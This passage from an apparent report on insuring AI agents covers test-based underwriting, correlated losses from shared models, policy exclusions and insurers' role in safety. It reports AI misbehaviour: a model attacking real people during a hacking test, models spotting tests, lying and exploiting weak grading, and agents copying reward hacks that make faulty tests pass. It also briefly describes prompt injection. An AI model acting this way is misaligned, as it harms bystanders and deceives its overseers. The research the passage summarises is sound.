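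A model's ability to detect that it is being tested probably matters less for most customer-service claims than for alignment research. A model that misinterprets the refund policy will usually get the deadline wrong whether or not it detects a test. Detection is a bigger problem where the model could behave differently outside tests, for example by taking a forbidden shortcut or using a payment tool without permission. These actions could also cause the largest losses.

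A bad result is useful evidence even if the model thought the situation was unreal. During a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. An insurer could similarly count a failed test heavily against an applicant and give less credit for a pass.

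Insurers can also choose tests that models find hard to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for measuring how easily models can identify a given test. Checking live conversations works better still, because they involve real customers.

Awareness also affects safeguards that an insurer might reward. Many companies use a second AI model to watch an agent and stop it before it does damage. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. A discount for monitoring may therefore become too generous as companies adopt newer models.

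### When the score affects the price

Once a test affects the premium, vendors have a reason to do well on it by any means available, and the simplest is to repeat it. An agent that makes an average of one serious error per 1,000 conversations has only a 5% chance of completing a test of 3,000 conversations without one. If the vendor can run the test five times and send the insurer the best result, the same agent has a 23% chance of showing no serious errors. With 20 attempts, the chance is 64%.

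Vendors can also tune an agent to questions they have already seen. A vendor that knows 500 of the test questions can write the correct answers into the agent's instructions, but this doesn't improve the agent's answers to other questions.

A model's score can improve on one kind of test without a similar improvement on others, even if nobody intended it. On a benchmark designed to tempt models to cheat, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. An insurer using only that benchmark would have offered a large discount for Fable. But Fable exploited grading flaws in an ordinary programming task, and peralice thinks it lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak grading about as much as Opus does.

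Cyber insurers found that applicants could pass a weak check without being clever. Proeve recalls in Insurance Thought Leadership that applicants said they had multi-factor authentication, but half the time they had not deployed it properly. Insurers began verifying the answers only after the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect brokers and clients to press AI insurers to keep assessments light, as they have in cyber insurance, where an insurer that asks too much can lose the customer to a competitor. Customers would most like a short test with familiar questions, which would also be the easiest to game.

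The insurer can prevent much of this by choosing the tester, drawing new questions each time from the company's recent conversations, and requiring the results of every run. If a vendor can raise its agent's score only by making it answer unfamiliar customers correctly, tuning the agent to the test gives the insurer what it wants. New questions cost little, but the cost of checking the answers limits how often an insurer can retest a company that pays a $5,000 annual premium.

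### Agents that change during the policy

A policy usually lasts a year, but a vendor may replace the model within weeks. In Epoch's October tests, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. In November, their successors scored 82% and 65% respectively. If the two rounds are comparable, replacing Fable 5.1 made a large difference to real work, while replacing GPT-6 Astra made almost none. Updates can also make an agent worse.

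Trout and colleagues recommend retesting about every three months, which would catch large changes but miss many smaller ones. Suppose the travel company's agent normally makes one serious error in 1,000 conversations, and the insurer retests it with 3,000. The insurer would expect three errors and might investigate if it found seven or more, which would happen only 3% of the time if the error rate had not changed. If the rate had risen fivefold, the insurer would notice 99% of the time. If the rate had doubled, doubling the expected loss, the insurer would miss the change about three times in five.

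An insurer can combine the results of repeated tests only if the agent stays the same. Four tests of 3,000 conversations each, with no serious errors, would show that an unchanged agent makes fewer than one serious error in 4,000 conversations. If the vendor changed the model before every test, each test would only rule out a rate above one in 1,000 for the version tested.

Researchers are developing better ways to detect changes in a model's behaviour, including the method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The method compares behaviour over time, so a model that recognises the test can defeat it. The paper measures this problem but does not claim to remove it. Insurers could at least use data from model developers on usage to learn when the model version had changed and a new test was due.

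An insurer may also prefer not to test a customer's AI system, because knowing about a fault could expose the insurer to liability. Proeve says he learned at a cyber insurance agency that an insurer that finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing can be held liable itself. An AI insurer that noticed a rising error rate and kept quiet could face the same accusation after a later claim. The policy could state in advance what happens when a test finds a fault. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of audits, with time in between to fix any faults. Companies that fix them would keep their terms, and the others would pay more or lose their cover at renewal.

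Despite these problems, a recent test describes the insured agent better than old claims do. Insurers can find out whether it also predicts new claims only by comparing its results with those claims as they come in.

### A study that insurers could run

Insurers could use existing methods to run the missing study of whether AI test results predict insured losses. It should cover one kind of agent, such as customer-service agents that can pay refunds, because an average across coding, trading and customer-service agents would be of little use for any of them.

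The main difficulty is getting enough claims to analyze. Suppose researchers divide the companies into two equal groups by test score, and 5% of all the companies make a claim each year. The table shows how much data they would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in claim rates between the groups at the usual 5% significance level.

| How much less often the better-scoring half claims | Claims needed | Policy-years needed |
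|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 75 | 1,500 |
| 33% | about 200 | 4,000 |
| 20% | about 640 | 12,800 |

These figures hold only if claims are independent, so the study would need more data if many agents used the same model. Specialist AI insurers are too small to supply enough data on their own. Armilla has evaluated more than 500 AI systems, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. If an insurer covered all of them and 5% led to a claim each year, it would have about 25 claims a year.

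Companies that already have cyber or technology errors and omissions insurance would be a better source of data. Many technology companies buy such policies with an AI endorsement, and insurers set the price from revenue, staff numbers, industry and past claims, without testing the AI. Ten insurers could each recruit 200 customers with suitable AI agents and follow them for two years, giving 4,000 policy-years. The insurers would also have to record AI claims they refused because of an exclusion, or the riskiest agents might appear to have no losses.

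An independent organisation should test each agent just before its policy starts, save the results, and keep them from the underwriters until the study ends. Premiums would then not depend on the scores, so vendors would have little reason to game the test. Insurers also could not use the scores to turn away the worst performers, whose claims the researchers need to see. Companies might share more with an independent tester, since Proeve finds that they fear insurers will use internal data against them in a dispute. As the one exception to this secrecy, the tester would have to tell the company about any fault that could cause serious harm, and the researchers would record the date of the repair.

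The main outcome should be the number and cost of claims caused by the agent, with each claim dated to the error rather than the lawsuit. Lawsuits take years, so the researchers should also count complaints, compensation and losses below the deductible, which are more common and appear sooner. Every company would have to record these in the same way. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that operational data can be accurate and still not support a given comparison. If one company's staff overrule its agent 500 times a month and another's do so 50 times, the first company may have a worse agent or just more attentive staff.

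The analysis must also allow for how much each company uses its agent. Suppose agents with good scores cause half as many claims per conversation, but companies trust them with three times as many conversations. Those companies will then make 1.5 times as many claims as the others, and a comparison per company would suggest that good scores are a bad sign. Public incident reports can't correct for this, which is why *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of AI agent failures, rules out using its data for risk scores or rankings of vendors. Insurers could collect the number of conversations and estimate

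expected claims = conversations × base rate × industry factor × size factor × score factor.

The researchers would fit this formula to the records of half the insurers, then use it to predict the other half's claims. They would also predict those claims without the score factor. If including the score factor did not improve the predictions, insurers could save the cost of the tests and price from usage, industry and size.

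Suppose instead that, among the companies held back for this check, the better-scoring half made 40% fewer claims per conversation, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 55%. That precision would require about 200 claims in that half alone, so the study would have to follow twice as many companies. A cautious insurer might start at the low end and take 20% off the expected loss, which would lower the travel company's premium by about $920. If the interval included zero, the insurer would have no grounds for a discount yet, although it might still look more closely at an applicant with a very bad score.

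A link between better scores and lower losses would justify charging better-scoring companies less, but it wouldn't show that raising a score prevents losses. Researchers could test that by offering a random half of the low-scoring companies help with fixing faults. If those companies' scores rose and their claims fell relative to the other half, insurers could reward improvement with more confidence. If only the scores rose, a discount would mostly reward companies for getting better at the test.

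Most of the agents in the study would be out of use by the time the results came out, so insurers would be relying on the testing procedure, which they could apply to new agents, rather than the old scores. They would still need to recheck the procedure every year, since new kinds of loss can appear as suddenly as ransomware did. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do better with self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide, than with most losses from generative AI. By the same reasoning, a study of mistaken refunds would probably give a useful answer first, since they are common and a company can check them against its own records. A study of wrongful-death suits over chatbots would give one last, because even ten insurers together might see only a few.

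## Losses that strike many policyholders at once

Even a test that ranked every applicant correctly would not measure accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once. Suppose two companies' customer-service agents have excellent scores and run on the same model. If the developer releases a faulty update, both agents could start promising customers nonexistent refunds on the same morning. Testing either agent alone cannot reveal this correlation between the two companies' claims, because it depends on both agents.

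### When selling more policies doesn't help

Insurers normally reduce the effect of chance by selling many policies. Suppose each policy's yearly loss has a standard deviation of σ (roughly, its typical distance from the average), and any two policies have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the average loss across n policies is then

σ√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

As n grows, 1/n shrinks towards zero but the rest approaches ρ, so the standard deviation never falls below σ√ρ.

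| Number of policies | Independent losses (ρ = 0) | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.24σ |
| 10,000 | 0.01σ | 0.22σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001σ | 0.22σ |

Even a correlation as low as 0.05 can leave an insurer exposed to a disastrous year. An insurer might have 10,000 customers like the travel company, each with a 5% chance a year of a $60,000 claim. In 99 years out of 100, 4.5% of the agents cause a claim. In the remaining year, a faulty model update makes 54% of them do so. The average is still about 5% a year, and the correlation between any two policies is about 0.05.

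European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If losses were independent, the insurer would face about 556 claims in that year, or $33 million. It could pay those claims from premiums alone, because it collects $50 million and has $35 million left after expenses. With the faulty update, it has to be ready for 5,400 claims, or $324 million.

The capital also raises the price. If investors want 8% a year for putting their money at risk, the insurer has to charge about $7,240 instead of $5,000. At that premium, it needs about $272 million of capital on top of its premiums, and the return on that capital comes to about $2,180 per policy. The travel company's expected loss is still $3,000, but it would pay 45% more because the other 9,999 policyholders could have losses in the same year.

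A policy limit of $1 million would not help here, because it only protects against very large individual claims, and this insurer has thousands of ordinary ones, each far below the limit.

Choosing customers by test score could make the problem worse. If agents built on one model score best, an insurer that prefers high scores will fill its portfolio with customers who depend on that model. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* describes a related danger, that developers who train for the same narrow benchmarks may make their models more alike. An insurer therefore has to record both which model each customer uses and how well the customer's agent performs.

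### NotPetya, CrowdStrike and the cyber insurers' response

For years, cyber insurers have faced the risk that one attack will hit many policyholders at once. In June 2017, attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Within hours it spread to the shipping line Maersk, the drug maker Merck and other companies that had little in common except a connection to an infected network. The White House later estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

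Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered damage to computers and data. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" and several governments had blamed the Russian military for the malware. In 2022 a New Jersey court ruled for Merck, reasoning that the exclusion was about armed conflict and that the insurers had not changed the wording to include cyber attacks. An appeals court agreed in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before the state's supreme court was to hear the case. The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with Zurich over a claim of more than $100 million and settled in 2022.

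Insurers responded by rewriting the exclusion. From March 2023, Lloyd's of London required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The policies also had to set out how the insurer and the customer would decide whether a state was responsible. An insurer can still struggle to prove that a state was responsible, since governments may take months to name an attacker or may never name one.

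War exclusions do not protect insurers from losses caused by accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but many companies needed days to repair their machines. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, a company that models outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, and that cyber insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. Waiting periods and large deductibles left customers with most of the cost.

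Waiting periods would protect an insurer much less from a faulty AI model. A computer crash is obvious, but an AI agent can appear to work normally while giving plausible wrong answers, as Trout and colleagues point out, so a fault might last for weeks before anybody reports it. In addition, waiting periods apply to business interruption, not to compensation for customers who relied on the answers.

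Cyber insurers also use catastrophe models to estimate how much a single event could cost them. Each model contains a catalogue of possible events, each with an estimated probability. For every event, the insurer works out which policyholders depend on the affected technology, how much each would lose and how much it would pay them. The insurer then adds up the payments to get figures such as the loss to expect once in 100 years. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of the modelling firm CyberCube, describes the four parts of an event in the firm's catalogue: who causes it, the method they use, the shared technology it passes through, and the losses that follow.

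An insurer can also use this kind of model to limit its exposure. If 4,000 of the 10,000 customers use one developer's AI model, and a fault causes a $60,000 claim from a fifth of them, the insurer pays $48 million. If it had accepted only 2,000 such customers, it would pay $24 million. To set such a limit, the insurer has to know which AI models its customers use. It also needs to know what they use them for, because the same fault might ruin one customer's refund decisions but only cause spelling errors in another's internal newsletter. An outside scan may show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but Laux and colleagues note that it cannot easily show what the company uses it for.

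### How one AI fault could reach thousands of companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80% of the enterprise market. Any of them can introduce a fault while its models keep running. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update about a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. If an insurer covered companies that gave financial or medical advice through that model, the risk could have changed for all of them on the same day.

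Trout and colleagues give two reasons why such a fault might not affect everyone. Each developer sells several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application vendors keep a model from another developer ready as a backup. A backup helps when a model goes offline, because the vendor can switch within minutes, but it doesn't help when a model gives a wrong answer that nobody has noticed.

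Two companies' risks may not be independent even if they use different developers. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even where providers differ. The same research found that systems that look independent may share weaknesses (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). An insurer that spread its customers evenly among the three developers would be less exposed to a faulty update from one of them, but no less exposed to a flaw shared by all three developers' models.

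Researchers have demonstrated several such flaws. Some prompts get past the safeguards of many different models. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and some versions make the agent pass the instructions on to other agents. An attacker could also exploit a weakness in the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting agents to other software. Trout and colleagues say that these attacks have so far been demonstrations, and that none has caused a major loss. Developers replace their models and tools every few months, so attackers have less time to exploit an old flaw.

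Agents also depend on companies other than the model developer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. Security researchers found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product. An insurer that asked customers only about their model developer would have missed this shared dependence. Munich Re has warned about shared suppliers, citing a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider that cost between $5 billion and $15 billion by industry estimates.

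A change in the law can also raise expected losses on otherwise unrelated policies at the same time. If an appeals court decided that companies are strictly liable for whatever their AI agents tell customers, the expected loss would rise on every policy covering that liability. No test of an AI system could predict such a ruling. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine contributed to a crisis in US liability insurance in the 1980s.

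### Agents that copy one another

Agents may also influence each other directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating spreads. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade the agent to write code just to satisfy the test, and told it to stop and report the problem if it could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

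In some experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. The results below come from several experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always labelled as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

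Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours. The experiment required one agent to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% were cheating at the end.

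The difference between 7% and 94% is a problem for an insurer even within one company. A tester who examined the agent on its own would have called it fairly reliable, but the policyholder might then put it in a team where it can see other agents' accepted work. An insurer could test for this by planting a cheat in the agent's records, much as a fault-injection test introduces a false report.

The choice of model also matters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so an insurer should not assume that one developer's models are always safer. The spread of cheating also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the networks.

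The experiments do not show that cheating would spread from one policyholder to another. The agents in them shared a record or a network. Agents at unrelated companies usually cannot read each other's work, though they might do so through a public code library, a supplier's shared memory or a website that both use. Trout and colleagues mention a small real example from 2023, when users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot posted its "evil" replies online. The chatbot found the posts through web searches, which made the behaviour easier to provoke. Insurers have reason to ask which sources their customers' agents share, but they cannot use Vaid's percentages to work out how much to add to a premium.

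### Excluding failures of the underlying model

An insurer could limit accumulation with the exclusion that Trout and colleagues recommend for losses from the underlying model. Suppose the travel company's agent tells a customer that the deadline for a refund is 30 days when it is 14. To apply the exclusion, a claims adjuster would need to show that the model was the more likely cause than the vendor's software or the company's instructions. In general, an insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. The adjuster would have to:

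1. identify the exact version of the model that gave the answer
2. recover everything it received, including the vendor's instructions, the conversation and any documents it looked up
3. run the same material through the model many times without the vendor's software, because a model can answer the same question differently each time
4. check whether the vendor's extra training, document search or instructions pushed the model towards the mistake.

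The evidence may still be inconclusive. If the model alone gets the deadline wrong in 2 of 100 attempts and the vendor's complete system gets it wrong in 3, the model can make the mistake by itself, but the vendor could also have added a check that caught it. The developer may have since retired that version of the model, or a web page that misled the agent may have changed. Even if the customer kept detailed logs, Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify the investigation.

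The exclusion also removes more cover than the insurer needs to. In the earlier example, model failures made up $600 of the travel company's $3,000 expected loss. In the portfolio with the faulty update, the rare bad year accounts for only about $300 of that $600 per policy. The other $300 would come from isolated mistakes, such as one wrong deadline for one customer, which don't affect many policyholders at once. A company that bought the policy to cover a chatbot's mistakes could lose much of that cover if the policy excluded false answers that originate in the model.

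A narrower exclusion could apply only when the same model fault causes losses at many companies. It would also be easier to prove that this exclusion applies. If thousands of agents from different vendors start making the same mistake on the day of an update, the vendors' software is an unlikely explanation, and one investigation can serve for all the claims. With this exclusion, the insurer could charge the travel company about $4,540 instead of $7,240. The company would save $2,700 a year by giving up cover that pays out an average of $300 a year. Many companies would take that offer, even though it leaves them uninsured in the worst year.

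Alternatively, the insurer could cap its total payments for any one fault. If it set the cap at $50 million and the faulty update caused $297 million of extra claims, each company would recover about 17% of its loss. The policy would have to define what counts as one fault. Trout and colleagues ask, for example, whether similar false answers caused by one bad dataset are a single loss. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center fought in court over whether the two plane crashes were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake.

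### The AI disaster scenarios of 2026

To choose a cap or a price, an insurer needs an estimate of how large an AI event could be. Laux and colleagues offer a starting point with six families of events:

- legal claims over an AI system's design or training data
- false or harmful output that a person then acts on
- bad decisions that the AI carries out itself
- physical damage
- attackers who use or manipulate AI
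- failures in the technology that AI systems depend on.

They expect these events to affect many kinds of insurance, so an insurer that counted only its cyber policies could underestimate its exposure.

Brokers have mostly issued warnings. Aon has warned that failures at major technology providers could expose insurers to systemic losses (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). Gallagher Re expects flaws in widely used models to cause losses that existing methods struggle to predict (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). In an announcement by Lockton, the technology chief of the AI insurer Armilla says systemic AI events will eventually happen. All four companies sell services or cover related to the risk.

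Underwriters' judgements vary by type of insurance. In its survey, the Lloyd's Market Association asked members to rate several scenarios, assuming their policies covered the loss. Members saw considerable potential for losses in professional services, because so many clients use language models. They rated the impact of a product recall scenario as "minimal" and an accident and health scenario as "low".

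Trout and colleagues give the largest published figure. They describe a disaster that causes about $100 billion of direct damage and then reduces US economic output by several trillion dollars over five years. Rosanes stresses that this is a scenario and not a forecast. It has no probability attached, so an insurer could not use it to set a premium.

Trout and colleagues want modelling firms to produce scenarios with estimates of the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years, as Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge have done for cyber attacks. They also want someone to track what share of agents depends on each developer, cloud provider and common tool, which nobody yet does systematically. An insurer can calculate what a correlation of 0.05 would cost, but needs this information to judge whether 0.05 is the right figure.

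### Where private insurance runs out

The insurer in the example can reduce its $272 million capital requirement by buying reinsurance. A reinsurer can hold that capital more cheaply because it also covers unrelated disasters. The same capital could back insurance against an AI fault, a Florida hurricane, a Japanese earthquake and a European flood, because two of them are unlikely to happen in the same year. The premiums for each risk would then have to fund only about a quarter of the investors' return.

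Reinsurance works less well if the reinsurer covers many insurers against the same AI fault. Ten insurers with identical portfolios could need $2.7 billion at once. A reinsurer can limit its exposure to hurricanes by covering houses in different places, but Gallagher Re warns in The Royal Gazette that an AI fault can cross industries and borders instantly.

Insurers can also raise money from investors with a catastrophe bond. Investors put money into a trust and receive high interest. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer takes some or all of the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get their money back at the end of the term. Because the trust already holds the full amount, the insurer need not worry that the investors will fail to pay.

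Catastrophe bonds are expensive. Suppose a $100 million bond has a 2% chance each year of paying out in full. The investors' expected loss is $2 million a year, but they might want $8 million of extra interest for accepting the risk. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. A bond for AI losses would be even harder to sell, because investors can check a hurricane's wind speed but know much less than a developer does about the flaws in the developer's model. Investors also couldn't price the risk until someone had estimated it, so a bond cannot replace the missing scenarios.

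Trout and colleagues think private insurers could handle, with some strain, AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. A faulty update that caused $5 billion of claims would fall within that range. They expect governments to bear most of the cost of larger catastrophes, for example if an AI-assisted attack disabled a country's power grid or helped to start a pandemic.

Insurers have paid more than $100 billion for natural disasters in several recent years, so size alone does not explain the boundary. But they collect far more in property premiums than in cyber premiums, which were about $16 billion worldwide in 2025. A $100 billion AI loss would equal more than six years of cyber premiums, though other kinds of insurance would cover some of it. An AI disaster could also reduce the value of insurers' investments just as claims arrived. AI-related companies have accounted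 for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched.

### Terrorism insurance after 9/11

The United States has already had to rebuild an insurance market after a catastrophe that insurers had not priced, the attacks of September 2001. Before then, most commercial property policies covered terrorism without explicitly naming it. Trout and colleagues put the property damage from the attacks at $42 billion in today's money, out of a total economic loss of about $150 billion.

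After the September 11 attacks, reinsurers, which bore most of the insured loss, stopped covering terrorism. The insurers that depended on them asked state regulators for permission to exclude it, and by early 2002, 45 states had agreed. Banks would not lend for large buildings without terrorism cover, so some construction projects stopped. Airlines also needed emergency help from the government to keep flying. The loss of insurance affected businesses throughout the country, even though the attacks had destroyed a small part of its property.

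In November 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, and the government shares the cost of a large attack. Under the terms that took effect in 2020, the government pays only if insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the kinds of insurance the act covers. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses, until total losses across the industry reach $100 billion.

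For example, an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums might face $700 million of claims after an attack:

insurer's deductible = 20% × $1 billion = $200 million

government's share = 80% × ($700 million − $200 million) = $400 million

insurer's total cost = $700 million − $400 million = $300 million

The insurer can now estimate its maximum loss much more easily, so it can sell cover that it would otherwise refuse. It still bears enough of the loss to have a reason to choose carefully which buildings it insures. The programme paid no claims in its first two decades, so the government's promise alone was enough to keep the market open.

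Insurers pay nothing in advance for the promise, although the government can recover some of its costs afterwards through a surcharge on policies. Trout and colleagues regard the programme as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. For AI, they think the government should ask for something in return, such as compliance with security requirements, disclosure or a premium. They also suggest that the industry collectively fund a layer of cover between private insurance and the state, as US nuclear power companies do.

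As it stands, the terrorism programme would not cover most AI disasters. The law covers only violent or dangerous acts committed to coerce civilians or influence a government, so a faulty model update would not qualify. It also excludes professional liability insurance, one of the main policies for mistakes by AI vendors. Congress would have to write a new definition, and an AI fault is harder to define than an attack because it may have no clear date or place. A model could give wrong answers for eight months before anyone connected the claims.

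However, the programme could help produce the missing estimates. Each year, the Federal Insurance Office asks insurers to calculate their losses from an imaginary terrorist attack. Trout and colleagues propose that the office choose an attack involving AI. Every participating insurer would then have to work out which of its policies would pay out for the same event.

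## Whether insurers have made policyholders safer

Exclusions, caps and reinsurance limit what an insurer pays after an AI disaster, but they don't make the disaster less likely. Many supporters of AI insurance hope insurers will also prevent losses by making customers take more care. Cyber insurers have tried this for years, and medical and car insurers for much longer.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" if people and companies cause less harm with it than they would under liability law, market pressure and self-interest alone. The comparison includes moral hazard, the carelessness that insurance itself encourages, so insurers get no credit for merely offsetting it.

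This is a demanding test. Without insurance, the travel company would pay $1,000 a year for the filter on its agent's replies, because the filter saves it an expected $1,800 in claims. With full cover, it would buy the filter only if it got a premium discount, and it would then be no more careful than it would have been without insurance.

The result is different for a start-up with only $20,000 in the bank. A $60,000 claim would cost it $20,000 and leave the customer short by $40,000. The filter cuts the chance of a claim by three percentage points, so it is worth only $600 to the start-up, which won't spend $1,000 on it. An insurer that had to pay the whole claim would save $1,800 on average, so it has good reason to require the filter. Trout lists other reasons companies take too little care without insurance, such as managers who are overconfident or expect a government bailout. Insurers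 have the most room to reduce harm in such cases.

### How insurers can influence a customer

*Regulation by Liability Insurance*, by the legal scholars Tom Baker and Rick Swedloff, sorts insurers' methods into seven categories, from pricing to dealing with public regulators. Several of the examples below come from Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012).

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
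| Price | Car insurers often take 20% off for Lojack, a transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars |
| Deductible | The travel company pays the first $10,000 of each claim |
| Condition of cover | A cyber insurer rejects applicants without multi-factor authentication |
| Monitoring | A cyber insurer scans its customers' networks during the policy |
| Advice | Pollution insurers send engineers to examine landfills |
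| Refusal to pay | An insurer cancels the policy of a company that lied on its application |
| Research and lobbying | Car insurers pay for crash tests and campaigned for compulsory airbags |

Insurers can keep applicants honest cheaply by refusing to pay claims when the application contained false answers. If checking an application costs $500, an insurer with 1,000 customers would spend $500,000 to check them all. Checking only the 50 customers who later make a claim costs $25,000, and anyone who lied still risks losing their cover. But a company may discover an innocent mistake on its form only when it needs the money.

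### The argument over private regulation

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. An insurer sees claims from thousands of customers and loses money if it misjudges a risk, whereas a government agency does not pay for the accidents it fails to prevent. An insurer that discovers a cheap safeguard can require it, lower its premiums and take customers from its rivals. It can also let customers choose. If a safeguard earns an $1,800 discount, a company will install it only if it costs less than that. A government rule would normally require the safeguard even of a company that would have to spend $5,000 on it.

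One of Ben-Shahar and Logue's strongest pieces of evidence concerns underground fuel tanks. Some US states ran funds that paid to clean up leaks. When a change in the law forced owners to buy private insurance instead, insurers charged careful owners less, and accidents fell by more than 20%. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite an estimate that the switch prevented 3,000 leaks in Michigan over eight years and saved $400 million in clean-up costs.

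Critics of this idea include Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who named it the "regulation thesis". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* summarises the critics' examples, such as insurers that underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information. The critics also see insurers' safety work as a partial remedy for a problem that insurance created, and Trout grants that they have a point.

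The fuel-tank study is good evidence that insurance with risk-based prices prevents more accidents than insurance without them. It does not settle the dispute, because it compares private insurance with state funds and not with having no insurance. Uninsured owners might have been even more careful. But many companies with polluting sites cannot afford a large clean-up, so some owners would probably have taken too little care, like the start-up.

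Insurers can do more than offset moral hazard when one customer's safeguard also protects others. Trout's example is fire insurance, since a fire-resistant house also protects the houses around it. Suppose a fire-resistant roof costs $1,000 and reduces expected losses by $600 for the owner and $800 for the neighbours. The owner would not buy it. An insurer that covered the whole street would save $1,400 and could profitably pay for the roof. But an insurer that covered the owner and only a tenth of the neighbours' losses would save $680, less than the price of the roof. In a competitive market, insurers may therefore have to pay for such safeguards jointly.

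### Security controls and loss ratios

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims records to learn which security measures worked, then reward companies that adopted them. Insurers did come to require multi-factor authentication (MFA) and endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which is the best evidence that some of this happened. Trout cites these requirements as proof that insurers can find safeguards of lasting value. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) writes that MFA became standard because insurers worried about cyber risk.

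Companies did adopt these controls. In the broker Marsh's surveys, the share with EDR rose from 82% to 91%. But ransomware was spreading at the same time, which gave both insured and uninsured companies a reason to improve their security. Selection could also account for part of the rise. If 820 of an insurer's 1,000 customers have EDR and the insurer turns away 90 of those without it, the share rises to 90% without any company installing EDR.

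Insurers could separate these explanations by comparing customers with different renewal dates. Suppose an insurer starts to require EDR in January. Customers that renew in January must install it then, while those that renew in December have most of a year longer. If the January group adopts it sooner and then makes fewer claims before December, the requirement probably made those companies safer. The comparison would have to include companies that lost their cover.

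Low loss ratios are weaker evidence of prevention. Trout calls cyber insurers' loss ratios "well controlled", but he uses them to argue that insurers charge enough in total. An insurer can have a much lower loss ratio than its competitors without making a single customer safer, in two ways:

- **Selection.** An insurer can lower its loss ratio by dropping its worst-rated customers, as Gallagher Re's study of security data suggested. The rejected companies still have their losses, either uninsured or at another insurer's expense.
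- **Price.** US-based insurers collected so much more after the ransomware surge that claims equal to 60% of their 2020 premiums would have been only 23% of their 2022 premiums.

To see whether insurers prevent claims, an analyst would have to count claims per company instead of per dollar of premium, and follow the same companies over time.

Comparing insured losses with losses across the whole economy has similar problems. Insurers reject some careless applicants, which makes insured companies look safer. But one study of US policies found that companies with past incidents were more likely to buy cover, which makes insured companies look riskier. Policy limits also hide growth in losses. If the typical loss grows from $1 million to $3 million, a policy with a $1 million limit pays the same amount for it.

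### What cyber insurers failed to do

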